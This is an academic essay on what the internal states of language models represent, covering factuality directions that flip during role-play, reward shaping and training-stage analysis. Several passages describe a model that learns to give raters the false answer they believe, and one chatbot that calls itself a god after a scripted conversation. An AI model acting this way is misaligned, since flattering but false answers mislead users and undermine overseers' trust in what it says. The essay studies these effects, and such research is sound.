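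With this sturdier direction, they tested two longer conversations. In one, which other researchers had already published, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed centres of energy in the body, and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither, and the researchers replayed the scripts as though it had. The margin for generic facts stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), it became negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

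| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness script | After chakra script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakra figures are the more telling ones, because people disagree about which answers to the consciousness questions are correct.

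The reversal was similar when the researchers repeated only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, instead of replaying someone else's. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. In the chakra conversation, adding an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies moved the scores for the topic partway back towards the correct answers.

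Stories had much less effect than conversations. The scores barely moved after the model had apparently written a story about a civilization inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a story about a language model, also named Gemma, that gains consciousness. The effect therefore depends partly on whether the model appears to have made a false statement in its own voice, and not just on the statement being in the prompt.

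The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed changes similar to the larger version's but somewhat weaker, while the 4-billion version changed little. The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B, a model from another family, but that model answered the subtler questions too poorly to be tested on the conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues could not show that the factuality direction influences what the model says, since they measured it after the answer was in place. They intervened on a different direction, which predicts a "yes" just before the model answers. Pushing along it made "yes" more likely in an empty context and after the consciousness conversation, but made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation. The researchers have not identified the mechanism behind any of these changes, and they tested only a few conversations.

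### Three readings of the reversal

The conversation may have changed the direction's content. A high score would then have meant at first that an answer was true, and by the end something else, such as that the answer fitted the conversation. The stable scores for generic facts count against this. In the same conversation, the direction still put the correct answer about sound in a vacuum on the factual side, so its meaning would have to have changed for chakras but not for physics. The change might instead be in the states for words such as "chakra", as the graph experiments would suggest. But then it is unclear why the scores moved with the speaker when two copies of a model argued over the same words.

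Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the model's states reorganize to suit the part it is playing, without a more fundamental change in what it knows or "believes". The direction could then mean throughout that an answer is true according to the current speaker. This explains the argument between the two copies and why generic facts survive, since someone who believes in chakras usually knows that sound needs air or some other medium. Stories have less effect because authors don't assert what happens in them. This reading fits Millikan's framework well. The direction's relational function would be to match the speaker's view, and the prompt would supply the speaker, as the branch supplies a colour for the chameleon to match.

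A sceptic can reply that the direction never meant truth or anyone's belief. Lampinen and colleagues' first direction failed on opposite day, and fitting a second one to withstand that prompt ruled out only one alternative. It might track whichever answer the conversation makes appropriate, for example. The model could still have a state that tracks the truth about chakras, in a direction that nobody has looked for. (No weights changed in these experiments, so they leave open whether a truthfulness direction stays stable from one training stage to the next.)

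An insincere character would help separate the last two readings. Suppose the model plays a salesman who knows that crystals cure nothing but assures his customers that they do. When a customer asks whether crystals cure illness, "No" should score as factual if the direction tracks the speaker's beliefs, and "Yes" should if it tracks the appropriate answer. To find out whether the model still tracks the truth elsewhere in its internal states, researchers could fit a direction on many roles and test it on roles and topics they had left out. If that direction still marked the correct answers after the chakra conversation, and altering it changed what the model said once the model stepped out of the role, the conversation had left a truth-tracking state intact.

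The claim that content changed needs a different test, because it is about how the rest of the network uses a score. Researchers could give the same statement the same high score before and after the conversation and compare the effects. If the later layers treated the statement both times as something the speaker accepts, the role reading could assign the same content to both. If they treated it as a fact about the world before the conversation and as a move in a game after it, that would be evidence of a change.

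Even this would show only how the model uses the state now, and on a historical theory content also depends on what training selected the mechanism for. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, rewarding one for staying in character and the other for correcting false claims whatever its role. If the reversals grew stronger in the first copy and weaker in the second, the rewards would be shaping how the mechanism responds to a role. A reversal that remained in the second copy would then be an error, while the same reversal in the first could be what training selected the mechanism to do.

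## The view that different stages fix different contents, or that no stage fixes a single one

Different training stages may have formed different internal states of a network. Suppose that pretraining built a state that varies with the facts, and preference optimization then built a mechanism that uses this state to predict which answer raters will like. On the division view, a stage fixes the function of whatever it formed or maintained, so the state's function is to track the facts and the mechanism's function is to win approval. This requires early states to survive later training while their use changes, and some experiments suggest that they do.

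Two stages of training may have shaped the same state. If they rewarded different things and no principle ranks one stage above the other, there may be no fact about what would make the state accurate.

### When the sources of function disagree

The division view can build on the account of functions that Shea (2018) gives in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Shea starts with what a whole system achieves. An outcome is one of the system's task functions if the system produces it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in varied conditions, and if some process has stabilized it. Besides natural selection and learning from feedback, survival can do this, because an outcome that has kept an organism alive helps to explain why the organism is still there to produce it. (Shea also recognizes functions that come from a designer's intentions, but he sets them aside because intentions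 already have content.)

These processes usually favour the same outcome. When a macaque reaches for a grape, getting it reinforces the habit and also feeds the macaque. But a rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, which does nothing for its survival and harms its chances of reproducing. Shea holds that the rat has still acquired a task function, and that functions with different sources may conflict. He doesn't rank these functions, though he thinks representations explain less in such cases than when the processes favour the same outcome.

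Some male spiders are a closer model of how different stages could fix different contents. They approach a female to mate even though she will then eat them. The states that guide the approach get their content from natural selection, because approaching females produced offspring. The states that regulate the spider's body can get theirs from having kept it alive. The two kinds of state serve conflicting ends, but each has its own content.

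Millikan doesn't rank purposes either. Trakakis's (2005) review of her book *Varieties of Meaning* (2004) explains that she treats the purpose of the eye-blink reflex, which is to keep objects out of the eye, as equal to a person's conscious intention not to blink. Both purposes come from some form of selection. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning* add that, on her view, people have many purposes, which may conflict, and no clear line separates the purposes of the whole person from those of a part. If someone manages to hold her eyes open for an optician, the reflex still has its function but has failed to perform it.

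*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) objects that a person's intentions can be distinguished from the neural mechanisms behind them, because the intentions are purposeful in a proximate sense and the mechanisms in an ultimate sense. Even if this is right about people, it would not help rank a network's training stages, because pretraining and preference optimization both adjust weights, and there is no special reason to treat either as expressing the purposes of the whole network.

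Shea's examples contrast different kinds of process, whereas pretraining and preference optimization would both count as learning. His definition has no rule that later learning cancels earlier learning. But it requires the system to produce the outcome robustly, so a chatbot that stopped giving the years printed on web pages might lose that task function. Shea also says, however, that a system can have task functions it can no longer perform. His account therefore leaves open whether a task function from pretraining survives post-training.

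### Different contents from a single task

Shea assigns task functions to whole systems, so his account doesn't directly assign different functions to a state and its reader. In his view, a part gets its content from the information it carries, if that information explains how the system performs its task.

He illustrates this with ALCOVE, a small neural network from 1992, and supposes it has been trained to sort objects into two boxes by category. Its input units respond to features such as brightness and size. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a particular object, and the output units respond to the object's category. A middle unit's activity therefore carries information about several things, including the object's features, which object it is, its category and the box it will end up in.

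To choose among these, Shea asks whether the network would sort better if one of the correlations were stronger and everything else stayed the same. For the middle layer, the result is a tie. Confusing two objects from the same category doesn't make the sorting worse, so a stronger correlation with the individual object would help exactly as much as a stronger correlation with the category. Shea breaks the tie by asking which assignment of content better explains how the network sorts. If the middle layer represented categories, the explanation would leave out the step from recognizing an object to classifying it, so he concludes that the layer represents individual objects.

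ALCOVE had one task and one training regime, but its layers represent different things. So different parts of a network can differ in content without any conflict between training stages. Even if a language model's only task were to win raters' approval, one of its states could represent the year a bridge opened, as a step towards predicting what they believe.

### An early state, its reader and the printed answer

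In the bridge example, suppose that R comes from pretraining and has the value for 1921, the year on most web pages. Suppose also that preference optimization has added a reader that combines R with signs that a person will judge the answer. This reader has its own internal state, Q, with the value for 1931, and the network then prints "1931".

| Part | What fixes the condition | Accurate if | Value | Verdict |
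|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, if pretraining selects for tracking text | Pretraining | Most pages print that year | 1921 | Accurate |
| R, if pretraining selects for tracking the world | Pretraining | The bridge opened that year | 1921 | Inaccurate |
| Q | Preference optimization | The raters believe the bridge opened that year | 1931 | Accurate |
| The printed answer | The English language | The bridge opened that year | 1931 | False |

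The division view doesn't settle the dispute about pretraining, so R has two rows. If R tracks text, the network gives a false answer although neither R nor Q is in error. Similarly, an exam candidate might correctly work out that the examiner believes a falsehood and give that falsehood as her answer. A theory that gave the whole network a single content would have to call the answer either a success or a failure, and would miss that the network succeeded at one thing by failing at another.

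Shea's test can also help show what R represents once the reader exists. Suppose R matched the actual opening years of all bridges more closely, with the reader unchanged. If the raters are right about most bridges, their approval might rise. But if the reader has learned to start from the pages' years and correct them towards what raters believe, a more accurate R could make the correction wrong, and approval might fall. In that case, R's match with the pages would explain the network's success, even though the task now comes from the raters.

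### One state with two histories

Division doesn't help if preference optimization adjusts R itself instead of building a reader. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2000) imagines a perceptual organ under selection to carry two kinds of information that don't quite coincide, each needed for a different purpose. She concludes that the organ would carry "equivocal content", and compares it with the peacock's tail, whose size and shape are a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. A trait can also be a compromise between periods, if an ice age favours one form, a warmer climate favours another and then the ice returns. But if a trait simply served one purpose and later another, she thinks any indeterminacy is confined to the transition, and calls it temporary and uninteresting.

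These cases resemble different training schedules. InstructGPT's developers mixed the pretraining objective into reinforcement learning, so two pressures acted at the same time, as on the peacock's tail. Developers who alternate between kinds of training create alternating pressures, like those of the ice ages. A single switch from training on web pages to training on raters' judgments is the case Millikan finds uninteresting, but her reason may not apply to networks. Selection in nature can continue until the transition to the new purpose is complete, whereas developers choose when to stop training and may release a network whose states remain partway through the transition.

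The usual objective for preference optimization rewards a compromise between the earlier model and the new preferences, because it penalizes departures from that model. With the stronger penalty in the calculation above, the optimal model raised the probability of 1931 but still favoured 1912.

Showing that R has a single content despite its mixed history requires a principle for ranking the stages. If the most recent stage takes priority, the last round of training fixes the content of every state, however brief that round was. Ranking stages by number of updates almost always favours pretraining, even for a state that preference optimization has rebuilt. Griffiths's test sets a separate period for each state, based on how long the state would take to decay if it were useless, but that period can include both stages.

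Millikan warns against confusing gaps in the evidence about selection with gaps in the facts. The warning applies well to frogs, because most of their history is lost and someone can always hope that the missing facts would settle what their signals mean. But developers could in principle record every update to a network, and the record might show how much R had helped the network match the pages and how much it had helped please the raters. If both contributions were large, the record still wouldn't settle which of them fixes what R represents, so ignorance of the history couldn't explain the remaining disagreement.

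A realist about content can accept this. Millikan allows a realist to say that some states have no content and others have no determinate content, as long as it is definite which states are which.

### What the frog dispute can contribute

A dispute with a similar structure concerns whether the frog's signal means a fly, food or something small, dark and moving. In Jerry Fodor's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all flies in the frog's surroundings are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have been equally good for frogs, so selection could not have favoured one over the other.

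The network's state R, however, differs from a frog's visual signal because its candidate contents conflict. The pages and the raters give incompatible years for the same bridge, whereas the frog's candidates usually occur together, along one route from the prey to the frog's offspring. This difference affects which solutions to the frog problem also work for R.

Nicholas Agar combines the candidate contents, so that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". The corresponding content for R would be the year that the pages print and the raters also believe. No year meets both conditions for the bridge whose year was misprinted, so every value of R would be inaccurate for that bridge, including the two that training rewarded.

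Manolo Martínez proposes that the signal represents the natural kind that explains why the properties usually occur together, so its content is roughly "there's a fly". This idea could be extended to networks. Web pages and raters agree about most bridges, usually because both got the date, directly or indirectly, from the actual opening. R would then represent the year the bridge opened, and both 1921 and 1931 would be errors. This would give R a single content without ranking the stages.

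However, an opening year isn't a natural kind, although Artiga has extended the approach to other contents. A more serious difficulty is that the raters may have learned their dates from the web. The text would then explain why pages and raters agree, and by the same reasoning R would represent what the text says. The proposal therefore works best where raters have evidence independent of the text.

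The frog example also gives some support to the idea that different states have different contents. According to the mainstream theories of vision that the Encyclopedia describes, the visual system represents an object's surface features before it represents deeper properties that matter for survival. If a frog had a separate state for each, Neander could be right about the first state and Millikan about the second. They still disagree because they assign different contents to the same signal.

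### Does division leave room for error?

If every stage and every reader adds a new content, a defender of division may always be able to find one that fits. When the network prints "1931", the defender can say that Q is accurate about what the raters believe. If Q doesn't match the raters' beliefs either, it may match the beliefs of the raters who supplied the last batch of comparisons. The disjunction problem would then return, because any apparent error would count as success at something else.

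The defender can prevent this by assigning contents on the basis of training, before looking at the disputed case. Suppose the network then confuses the bridge with another of the same name, and R takes the value for 1887, a year that no page gives for the bridge in question. R is inaccurate on either reading. Q is inaccurate if it takes the value for 1921 while the raters believe 1931. Either part can therefore be inaccurate and lead to a false answer, but the network can also give a false answer when both are accurate.

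There must also be a limit on how many contents to assign, and Shea's discussion of the brain's sense of number suggests one. A region of the parietal cortex responds to how many things a person has just perceived, whether they were tones, flashes or objects. Shea prefers to say that this region always represents number, and that a separate state represents the kind of item, because this better explains how people can compare a number of tones with a number of objects. The alternative is to say that the region represents the number of tones in one context and the number of flashes in another.

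He does accept that some motor commands have two contents. A command that drives an animal's muscles may also go to its perceptual systems, where it carries the information that the animal is moving by its own action. The motor and perceptual systems rely on the signal for different things. By this standard, R would have two contents only if two readers relied on different information in it.

A match between a state and something outside the network is not enough to justify assigning the state another content. Williams points out that structural correspondences are so common that a match can be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with something else that better explains the system's behaviour. A probe that recovered the raters' beliefs from Q would therefore not show that Q represents them. To show that, researchers would have to alter Q while leaving R alone and check whether the answers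 stopped following the raters, then alter R and find that the effect on the answers passed through the reader. If they couldn't change one without changing the other, they would have no good reason to treat R and Q as two states, and the problem of one state with two histories would return.

### Where the stages agree

Indeterminacy may matter little if pages and raters rarely conflict. Suppose they agree about 95 bridges in 100. If they both date one of those bridges to 1903, the value for 1903 is accurate whether R represents the pages' year or the raters' year. We can then say whether R is accurate about those 95 bridges without knowing which of the two it represents, but not about the other five. Bergman similarly argues that the indeterminacy of the frog's signal is "well-behaved", more like vagueness than a radical failure of meaning, and that there are good reasons to think it doesn't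 extend to human beliefs.

When the stages agree, they give the same verdict on whether R is accurate, but R's content is still indeterminate. As Fodor's example of the flies shows, two properties that have always occurred together are still two properties, and the next bridge could have one without the other. If the pages and raters share a mistake, the mistaken value also counts as accurate under both candidates, and it counts as an error only if the actual opening year is added as a third candidate.

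The five disputed bridges are also not a random sample. They will include popular misconceptions that the raters recognize as false, and cases where the raters are mistaken and the web is correct. People have the most reason to compare a model's internal states with its answers in these cases, but the indeterminacy view leaves open what those states represent.

A later stage can also make content more determinate. Shea gives the example of an animal that has learned to associate two things by classical conditioning but doesn't yet use the association. At that point, the association's function is only to track something useful that correlates with patterns in the animal's input, so its content is highly indeterminate. The association can acquire a much more specific function once it guides behaviour and feedback stabilizes that behaviour.

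Later training might similarly settle the content of a state that pretraining left indeterminate between "this multiplication is correct" and "people usually write this". If developers then trained the network on multiplications, using a program to calculate the right answers, the state would help to earn reward only where it matched the arithmetic, and no longer where it matched common mistakes. This training would favour the first content over the second for as long as it continued, and the two stages together would fix what the state represents.

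## Whether gradient updates are selection, and what keeps an early function in place

Anyone who says that a training stage fixes content by giving states functions treats weight updates as a kind of selection. In standard selection, variants exist side by side and some leave more descendants than others. But a network in training has only one set of weights at each step, and the next step replaces it with a slightly different set.

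Goldstein and Levinstein regard training as a form of artificial selection, because weight configurations that reduce the error are more likely to persist. In their view, the crucial difference from biological evolution is that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They think teleosemantics can ignore this difference, because both processes supply a goal and a contrast between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. The usual definitions of function support them on randomness, because they place no condition on how variants arise. But those definitions do require that a trait be present because of what earlier instances of it did, and it is less obvious that a weight update meets this condition.

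### What varies and what remains

An update follows the gradient, a list with one slope for each weight. The slope measures how much the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger and the others stayed the same. In effect, the algorithm compares the network with slightly different versions that never exist, whereas natural selection requires variants that actually live.

A network goes on to the next training step whether it predicts well or badly, whereas a frog that catches nothing leaves no offspring. Bad predictions usually lead to a larger change in the network, but an update affects only how far each part moves. If an update selects anything, it selects among the network's parts, such as its states and its dispositions to give certain answers.

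Theories that require copying could apply to training if the network after an update counts as the offspring of the network before it. Bourrat treats animals that survive after reproducing in a similar way. If a tall animal has one tall and one short offspring and survives, there are as many tall and short animals as if it had died and left two tall offspring and one short one. But a lineage with one member in each generation contains no competition, so theories that require selection among rivals don't apply to it. Buller's weak theory can, because it requires only that a trait help to bring about its own reproduction.

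### Answers that compete and texts that correct

Reinforcement learning does involve real variants. Suppose the model answers the bridge question four times, with 1912, 1912, 1921 and 1931, and the reward model gives 1 to 1931 and 0 to the others. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt. In the simplest version, it subtracts the average reward, 0.25, so 1931 gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. The update makes answers with positive scores more probable and answers with negative scores less probable.

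These are actual attempts with consequences, much like the infant's cries in Garson's example of trial and error. They also share something like the common resource that his definition requires, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so one disposition can gain only if others lose. Probability isn't quite a resource in the way water is, but the effect on competing dispositions is real and doesn't depend on where an observer draws a boundary.

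In next-token training the network attempts nothing. The page supplies the right token, and the update raises its probability. Mathematically, though, the two procedures are close. Suppose the network sampled a token $v$ with probability $p_v$ and received a reward of 1 if it matched the page's token $y$, and 0 otherwise. The average update would point in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}[v=y]\,\nabla_\theta \log p_v\big] = p_y\,\nabla_\theta \log p_y$$

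where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. Next-token training moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log p_y$, which is the same direction. If $p_y$ is 0.1, its step is ten times as large as the average step of trial and error.

Trial-and-error learning and next-token training differ more in their histories than in the directions of their updates. If the right token has a probability of one in a million, trial and error would reinforce it only about once in a million attempts, while next-token training raises its probability immediately. The disposition to print that token therefore grows stronger without ever having led to a success. At the level of outputs, this makes next-token training closer to instruction than to selection.

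For internal states, the comparison with selection works better. An update strengthens a state's response to its input if a stronger response would have made the correct token more probable. The size of the change grows with the state's influence on the output, and is zero if the state has no influence. States that favour the correct token also share a limited amount of error. The error on that token's score is $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the token's probability, so once some states have raised the probability to 0.99, only 0.01 is left to strengthen the rest. If Garson accepts error as a shared resource, his theory can assign functions to internal states in pretraining too.

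Someone who denies that updates are selection could still hold that the states have functions. Brandon Conley, whose objection Garson discusses, holds that a synapse can't have a direct function because synapses don't reproduce, but that it can have a derived one if a mechanism such as synaptic pruning has the function of producing synapses like it. Similarly, engineers copy training algorithms from one project to the next because those algorithms lower the loss, so the network states that the algorithms build could have the derived function of helping to lower it. This wouldn't settle the dispute about stages, because each stage has its own loss.

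### Choosing among checkpoints

Suppose developers save ten copies of a network, called checkpoints, at different points in training, then test them and release the best one. These variants exist side by side, and the released one is reproduced thousands of times as people download it.

However, choosing one checkpoint out of ten provides at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information, far too little to favour each of thousands of internal states separately. The choice could give the state R a function only if the checkpoints differed in R and that difference affected which one was chosen. If all ten answered questions about bridges equally well, the choice would do nothing to maintain what R does.

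| Process | Theories that require selection among copies (Millikan, Neander, Godfrey-Smith, Griffiths, Schwartz) | Garson | Buller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token updates | Not met directly, though Millikan can appeal to derived functions | Met for internal states, if error counts as a shared resource | Met, if the updated network counts as offspring |
| Sampled and rewarded answers | Met only if repeated answers count as copies | Met for dispositions to answer, if probability counts as a shared resource | Met on the same condition |
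| Choice among checkpoints | Met for states that affected the choice | Met for the same states | Met |

On a strict reading of the theories in the first column, most of what pretraining builds would therefore have no function, unless it has derived functions. Defenders of these theories can relax the copying requirement, as Garson does, and keep their claims about timing.

### Better answers without selection for them

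Even when training rewards sampled answers, an improvement in a model's answers doesn't show that training selected for it. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and by 24.1 points with rewards for incorrect answers. The paper's 2026 ICML version reports a gain of 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers.

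A random reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. Shao and colleagues' explanation is clipping, which in GRPO limits how far a round of updates can move an output's probability. Suppose the limits are 80% and 120% of the old value. For an output with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never stops its rise, but it does stop its fall at 0.68. An output with a probability of 0.02 has to stop rising at 0.024. Updates from random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often, which in this model included reasoning in the form of computer code, a behaviour it learned in pretraining.

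*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to benchmark problems that had leaked into the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that spurious rewards shift the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs.

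The effect also depends on the model and the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, reports that the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025. It leaves the explanation open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

Part of the improvement may not have required training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reported gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training. Shao and colleagues' own post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a "spurious prompt" that improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt.

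These results matter for the view that post-training gives states a truth-directed function. If a state grows as strong under random rewards as under correct ones, the correctness of the rewarded answers doesn't explain its growth. A run with random rewards could therefore serve as a control. Only a state that grows stronger under correct rewards than in the control is a candidate for having gained such a function in post-training.

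### A network with three weights

A toy network can show how later training maintains or weakens an early state. It is an illustration, far simpler than any language model. It has two inputs: a fact $x$, which is +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the rater's wish $a$, which is +1 if the rater wants to hear "yes" and −1 if the rater wants to hear "no". It has one internal state, $h$, and one output, $y$:

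$$h = u x, \qquad y = w h + v a$$

A positive $y$ means "yes". Suppose pretraining has left the weights at $u = 1$, $w = 2$ and $v = 0$, so $h$ matches the fact and the output depends only on $h$. The raters now reward the answer they want. When they reward "yes", the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y})$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update changes the weights by

$$\Delta u = 0.1\,s\,w\,x, \qquad \Delta w = 0.1\,s\,h, \qquad \Delta v = 0.1\,s\,a, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{y}}$$

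The factor $s$ is the probability that the network still gives to the unrewarded answer.

| Case | $y$ before | $s$ | New $u$ | New $w$ | New $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict: the statement is false and the rater wants "yes" ($x = -1$, $a = +1$) | −2 | 0.881 | 0.824 | 1.912 | 0.088 |
| Agreement: the statement is true and the rater wants "yes" ($x = a = +1$) | 2 | 0.119 | 1.024 | 2.012 | 0.012 |

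The conflict weakens both the state and the output's reliance on it, while the agreement strengthens both. The conflict changes $u$ about 7.4 times as much, because the network had confidently given the unrewarded answer. But from this starting point, the average update strengthens $h$ if conflicts make up less than about 12% of cases. If raters want the truth about 95 of every 100 bridges, $u$ rises by about 0.014 per update on average. In that case, preference training maintains a state that pretraining built, because the state's match with the facts usually earns approval.

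The weight $v$ grows in both cases, since the rater's wish always predicts the reward. This growth reduces the error that would otherwise have strengthened $h$. If $v$ had already reached 3, an agreement would raise $u$ by only 0.0013, about an eighteenth of the change in the table. If training with 5% conflicts went on indefinitely, $v$ would keep growing and the product of $u$ and $w$ would settle near 1.47. The state would still match the fact, but the answer would follow the rater's wish whenever the two conflicted.

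If $w$ were 0, the output would ignore $h$ and the gradient update to $u$ would also be 0. The state would be useless, but gradient updates alone wouldn't remove it. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it removed 0.1% each time, an unused $u$ would halve in about 690 updates. This rate could set the length of Griffiths's period for a state.

A vanishing gradient corresponds to Schwartz's useful trait that no longer varies. Suppose training has raised $u$ to 2 and $w$ to 4, with $v$ still at 0. In an agreement, $y$ is 8 and $s$ is about 0.0003, so $u$ rises by only 0.00013, although the answer depends on $h$ as much as before.

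Griffiths's theory partly solves this problem by also counting selection that would have acted if mutations had not been unexpectedly rare. If a disturbance halved $u$ in the well-trained network, the next agreement would push it back up with a step more than 50 times as large as before. But small gradients are expected in a well-trained network, so a defender has to widen the clause to say that a state keeps its function for as long as training would repair it. Some of these repairs happen in a real network, because updates from other texts keep disturbing shared weights.

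### What the penalty protects

In preference optimization, the penalty for moving away from the reference model gives an early function some protection. As in the earlier calculation for the bridge, the best model under that penalty, $\pi^*$, gives each answer its reference probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives a true answer a probability of 0.7 and a flattering one 0.3, and the rewards are 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the flattering answer's share is multiplied by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ before rescaling:

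$$\pi^*(\text{true}) = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 7.39} \approx 0.24$$

With $\beta = 2$, the factor is only $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and the true answer keeps a probability of 0.59. The two answers become equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 1.18. If they earned equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities would stay at 7 to 3 for any $\beta$. The penalty preserves distinctions that raters don't care about, and it slows the loss of distinctions that they reward the model for dropping.

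The penalty favours answers because the reference model would give them, whether or not they match the facts or the web pages. On a modern-history theory, if a state survives only because of the penalty, its function would change to reproducing that earlier model's answers.

The penalty also applies only to outputs. In the toy network with $v = 0$, the pairs $u = 1, w = 2$ and $u = 0.5, w = 4$ give the same answer to every input. So does the pair $u = -1, w = -2$, in which $h$ has the opposite sign, so it is positive when the statement is false. The penalty is zero for all three pairs, although their internal states differ. In a language model, the penalty covers only the prompts used in training, so answers to other prompts can change without directly increasing the penalty.

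Mixing pretraining text into later training, as InstructGPT's developers did in 2022, protects early functions differently, by applying the original success condition again instead of imitating its results. In the toy network, a mixed-in text would have no rater, so $a = 0$. If the text affirms a true statement, one update raises $u$ to 1.024 and $w$ to 2.012 and leaves $v$ at 0. About seven such texts would undo the effect of one conflict on $u$. Mixed-in text maintains a state's old effect only if the text uses that state, so recipes would do little to maintain a network's states for bridges.

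### Weights that stay the same

If later training left most weights unchanged, early states might survive without special protection. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning (in which they include DPO). Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. When they repeated two of the training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly identical models.

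They thought so few weights changed mainly because the training used texts to which the model already assigned high probability. DPO changed few weights in a model first fine-tuned on similar data, but about 93% of them in a model without that fine-tuning. The penalty made little difference, since 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without it.

Later work corrected this interpretation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, traced the unchanged weights in their own experiments to bfloat16, a compact format for storing numbers. Between 1 and 2, it stores only multiples of 1/128, so adding 0.0013 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Models trained in a more precise format performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) also found that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared once rounding no longer hid small changes, and it rejected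 Mukherjee and colleagues' view that the gradients were zero. It argued that rounding alone can't explain the pattern, because reinforcement learning repeatedly concentrates its visible changes in the same regions of a given model. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) again found fewer changed weights after reinforcement learning in bfloat16, though the number grew as training continued.

An unchanged weight is weak evidence about function. In one model, Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 72% of the weights had never changed, while another 8% had received updates that cancelled out. Only the second group shows opposing pressures. Bourrat similarly describes a population in which tall animals leave more offspring but some of those offspring are short, so the proportions stay the same even though selection is acting. The 72% may have had no noticeable effect on the reward, or their updates may have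 been too small to store. Unchanged weights also don't guarantee unchanged states, because a state depends on many weights in the layers before it, and Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every layer.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that smaller updates might explain why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed the difference but found another explanation for it. They used each method, with no explicit penalty, to train a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. They then tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Scores on these benchmarks stayed nearly constant as the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but fell with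 supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the *new* task had moved from its original ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. Changes in weights or internal activations predicted forgetting much less well.

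Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to the original because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose the model answers "1912" with probability 0.6, "in 1912" with probability 0.3 and "1921" with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 for either correct phrasing. The nearest model that always earns the reward gives the correct phrasings probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, keeping their old ratio. Its divergence from the original is about 0.11. If every demonstration reads "in 1912", supervised fine-tuning pushes that phrasing towards a probability of 1, where the divergence is about 1.20, because the model has also lost the equally correct "1912". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with rewards of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning converges on the nearest model that always earns the reward.

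Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it penalizes wrong answers. A method that sampled the model's own answers and reinforced only the correct ones preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that penalized wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. In the small network, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They don't know why larger shifts disrupt old abilities, and they haven't tested the largest models.

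Staying close to the original model doesn't protect a true answer that raters reject. If only "1931" earns the reward, then even the fully rewarded model closest to the original always says "1931". The parts of the original model that survive are mainly those the new rewards don't affect, and they survive because training hardly changes them. Griffiths's theory can let these parts keep their old functions for much longer than Schwartz's does.

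A network's internal states can also change while its benchmark scores stay stable. Shenfeld and colleagues found that internal activations drifted during training, and that the relation between this drift and forgetting differed between training methods. Researchers have to examine a particular truth-tracking state before and after training to find out whether it has survived.

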